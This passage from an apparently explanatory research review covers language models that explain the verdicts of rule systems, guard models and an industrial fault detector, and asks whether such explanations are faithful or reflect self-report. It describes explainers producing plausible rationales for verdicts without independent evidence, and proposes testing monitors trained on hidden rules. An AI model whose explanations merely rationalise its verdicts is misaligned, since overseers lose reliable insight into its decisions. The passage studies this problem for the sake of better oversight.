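Without the rules, the smaller open models named a true reason less often, by 11 to 30 points. Their recourse validity changed in both directions, falling 19 points for Gemma-4-12B and rising 29 for Gemma-3-12B. The gain may have occurred because a model without the rules mentions more of the suspicious-looking facts and so happens to include more of the reasons. An explanation can therefore become more useful even when the model has less information about how the system made its decision.

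### Which true reason the explainer picks

When several reasons are true, the choice between them can reflect the explaining model more than the system it explains. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* tested this on GlassGate, an invented set of rules that blocks some of an AI agent's actions. In one version, the prompt stated that every matching rule applied independently and that their order had no meaning. Five open models each gave a single reason for each refusal. Pairs of models gave the same reason 60% to 80% of the time, compared with 37% to 48% by chance. All five most often named the rule against sending data to unknown domains. The rules gave it no priority, so the models probably chose it because it sounds more serious.

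*Procedure without Judgment* (2026) gave models tools for investigating GlassGate and asked them for an exact minimal reason, a set of facts that is enough for the decision and includes nothing unnecessary. Claude Haiku 4.5 found one in 58% of cases. When also told to drop any cited fact that the decision didn't need, it found one in 75%.

This is good practice for finding a single exact reason, but it could make the housing explanation worse. Suppose a model has correctly cited both the assets and the home. The assets alone are enough for the refusal, so the instruction would have the model drop the home. The explanation would be exact and minimal, but the family would again be told only about the assets. The two tests of "poison" and the account line conflicted in the same way, because one measured what was enough for the verdict and the other measured what would change it.

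### Explaining an industrial detector

Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, used language models to explain the decisions of an industrial monitoring program. The program tracks a sensor reading, such as the water level in a tank. When the reading departs from its expected value, the program classifies the cause as a real change in the level, a faulty sensor, or data corrupted on the way to the software, or it returns "undetermined". A language model then receives the decision and the supporting evidence and writes a short explanation for the operator.

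A second program checks each explanation against six rules:

- It must have the required format.
- It must state the cause that the detector decided on.
- Every number in it must appear in the information the model received.
- The recommended next step must fit the cause.
- It must not assert a different cause.
- It must have at most 80 words.

If an explanation breaks a rule, the operator gets a standard text instead. Klymenko tested four local models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on 260 simulated incidents, and ran one of the models in two software frameworks. Of the 1,300 explanations, 1,296 passed, and the other four failed only because they lacked a closing bracket.

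The detector's decision was wrong in 26 of the incidents, and every accepted explanation of these incidents stated that wrong decision. The system's rules required this, so it doesn't show that the models believed the decisions. The models probably couldn't have corrected many of these errors anyway. When Klymenko gave them the evidence without the decision, three found the true cause in only 1 of the 26 incidents, and the fourth found it in 9. The fourth model also disagreed with the detector in 89 of the 234 incidents that the detector got right, so letting it overrule the detector would have done more harm than good.

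The reason for most of these errors is probably one that Klymenko sets out in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry* (2026), the paper that introduced the detector. In simplified form, a reading is

y = x + b + noise,

where x is the true level and b is the sensor's error. If b creeps up slowly, the readings look exactly as they would if x had risen at the same rate, so no test on that sensor alone can tell the two apart. The detector correctly blamed the sensor for only 2 of 207 such drifts, and it attributed 176 to a real change in the level. With a second sensor that measured how fast the level was changing, it blamed the faulty sensor in 198 of 213.

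An explanation of such an error can accurately describe why the detector decided as it did and still be wrong about the tank. The operator might read that the level rose steadily at a plausible rate, when in fact it may not have risen at all. The operator would need the second sensor to find this out, because a better explanation of the first sensor's readings wouldn't reveal it.

The six rules also let some errors through. Klymenko, who built the system, rated 46 of 50 accepted explanations as faithful to the decision and its evidence. Two explanations wrongly gave 40 seconds as the time a sensor value had been stuck. This was the time between the first alarm and the decision, but the number was in the model's input, so it passed the check. Many other explanations were safe but contained almost no information. Only 14% of the smallest model's explanations quoted a measurement from the evidence,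 compared with 65% of the largest model's.

If the pet owners' forum had a separate model explain its guard model's verdicts, it should expect the same thing. Given the verdict "unsafe" and the post about poisoning a dog, the explainer would write a sensible argument for that verdict. The argument would give the moderator no independent evidence that the verdict was right, and it would not mention the account line unless the explainer could detect that the line had affected the verdict.

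### Why this doesn't test self-report

To explain a refusal under written rules, a model has to read the rules, compare them with the facts and notice every rule that applies. It needs no information about its own activations. A model could therefore score 100% on recourse validity and still be unable to say why it had flagged a post a moment earlier. It could also score badly because it overlooked the last of four rules, even if it can report accurately on itself.

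In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) asked three models about simple planning problems, such as which move in a slippery grid was best, and compared the answers with exact computed ones. The models passed 85%, 70% and 43% of the tests, while random answers passed 51%. Gross and Spieker argue that a model that fails such questions can't reliably explain another program's choices in that setting. They add that passing doesn't show that the model's wording is faithful to its own computation.

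Self-report would require privileged access to the model's own internal states, which a separate explainer doesn't have. The results of Mayne and colleagues and of Li, Guo and colleagues are consistent with some privileged access. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites work in which models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random their output is) than that of other models.

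Some older systems could explain their decisions because people had written their rules. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, could show which rules it had applied to reach a decision. A guard model that reads a written policy may look similar, since a forum could compute which parts of its policy a post breaks. That would show only which verdict the policy supports and why, because the guard model might have reached the same verdict from the account line.

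A fairer test would use a monitor that follows a rule the researchers know but never put in its prompt. They could train the monitor on verdicts from a hidden rule, such as flagging any post that mentions both a dog and a medicine, and check that it follows the rule on new posts. They would then ask it to explain its verdicts, and ask a different model to explain the same verdicts from the posts and labels alone. If the monitor named the hidden rule more often, that would be some evidence that its explanations reflect how it reached its verdicts. The researchers would still have to check that it had not learned a similar rule that usually gives the same verdicts, because an accurate explanation would then count as a mistake.
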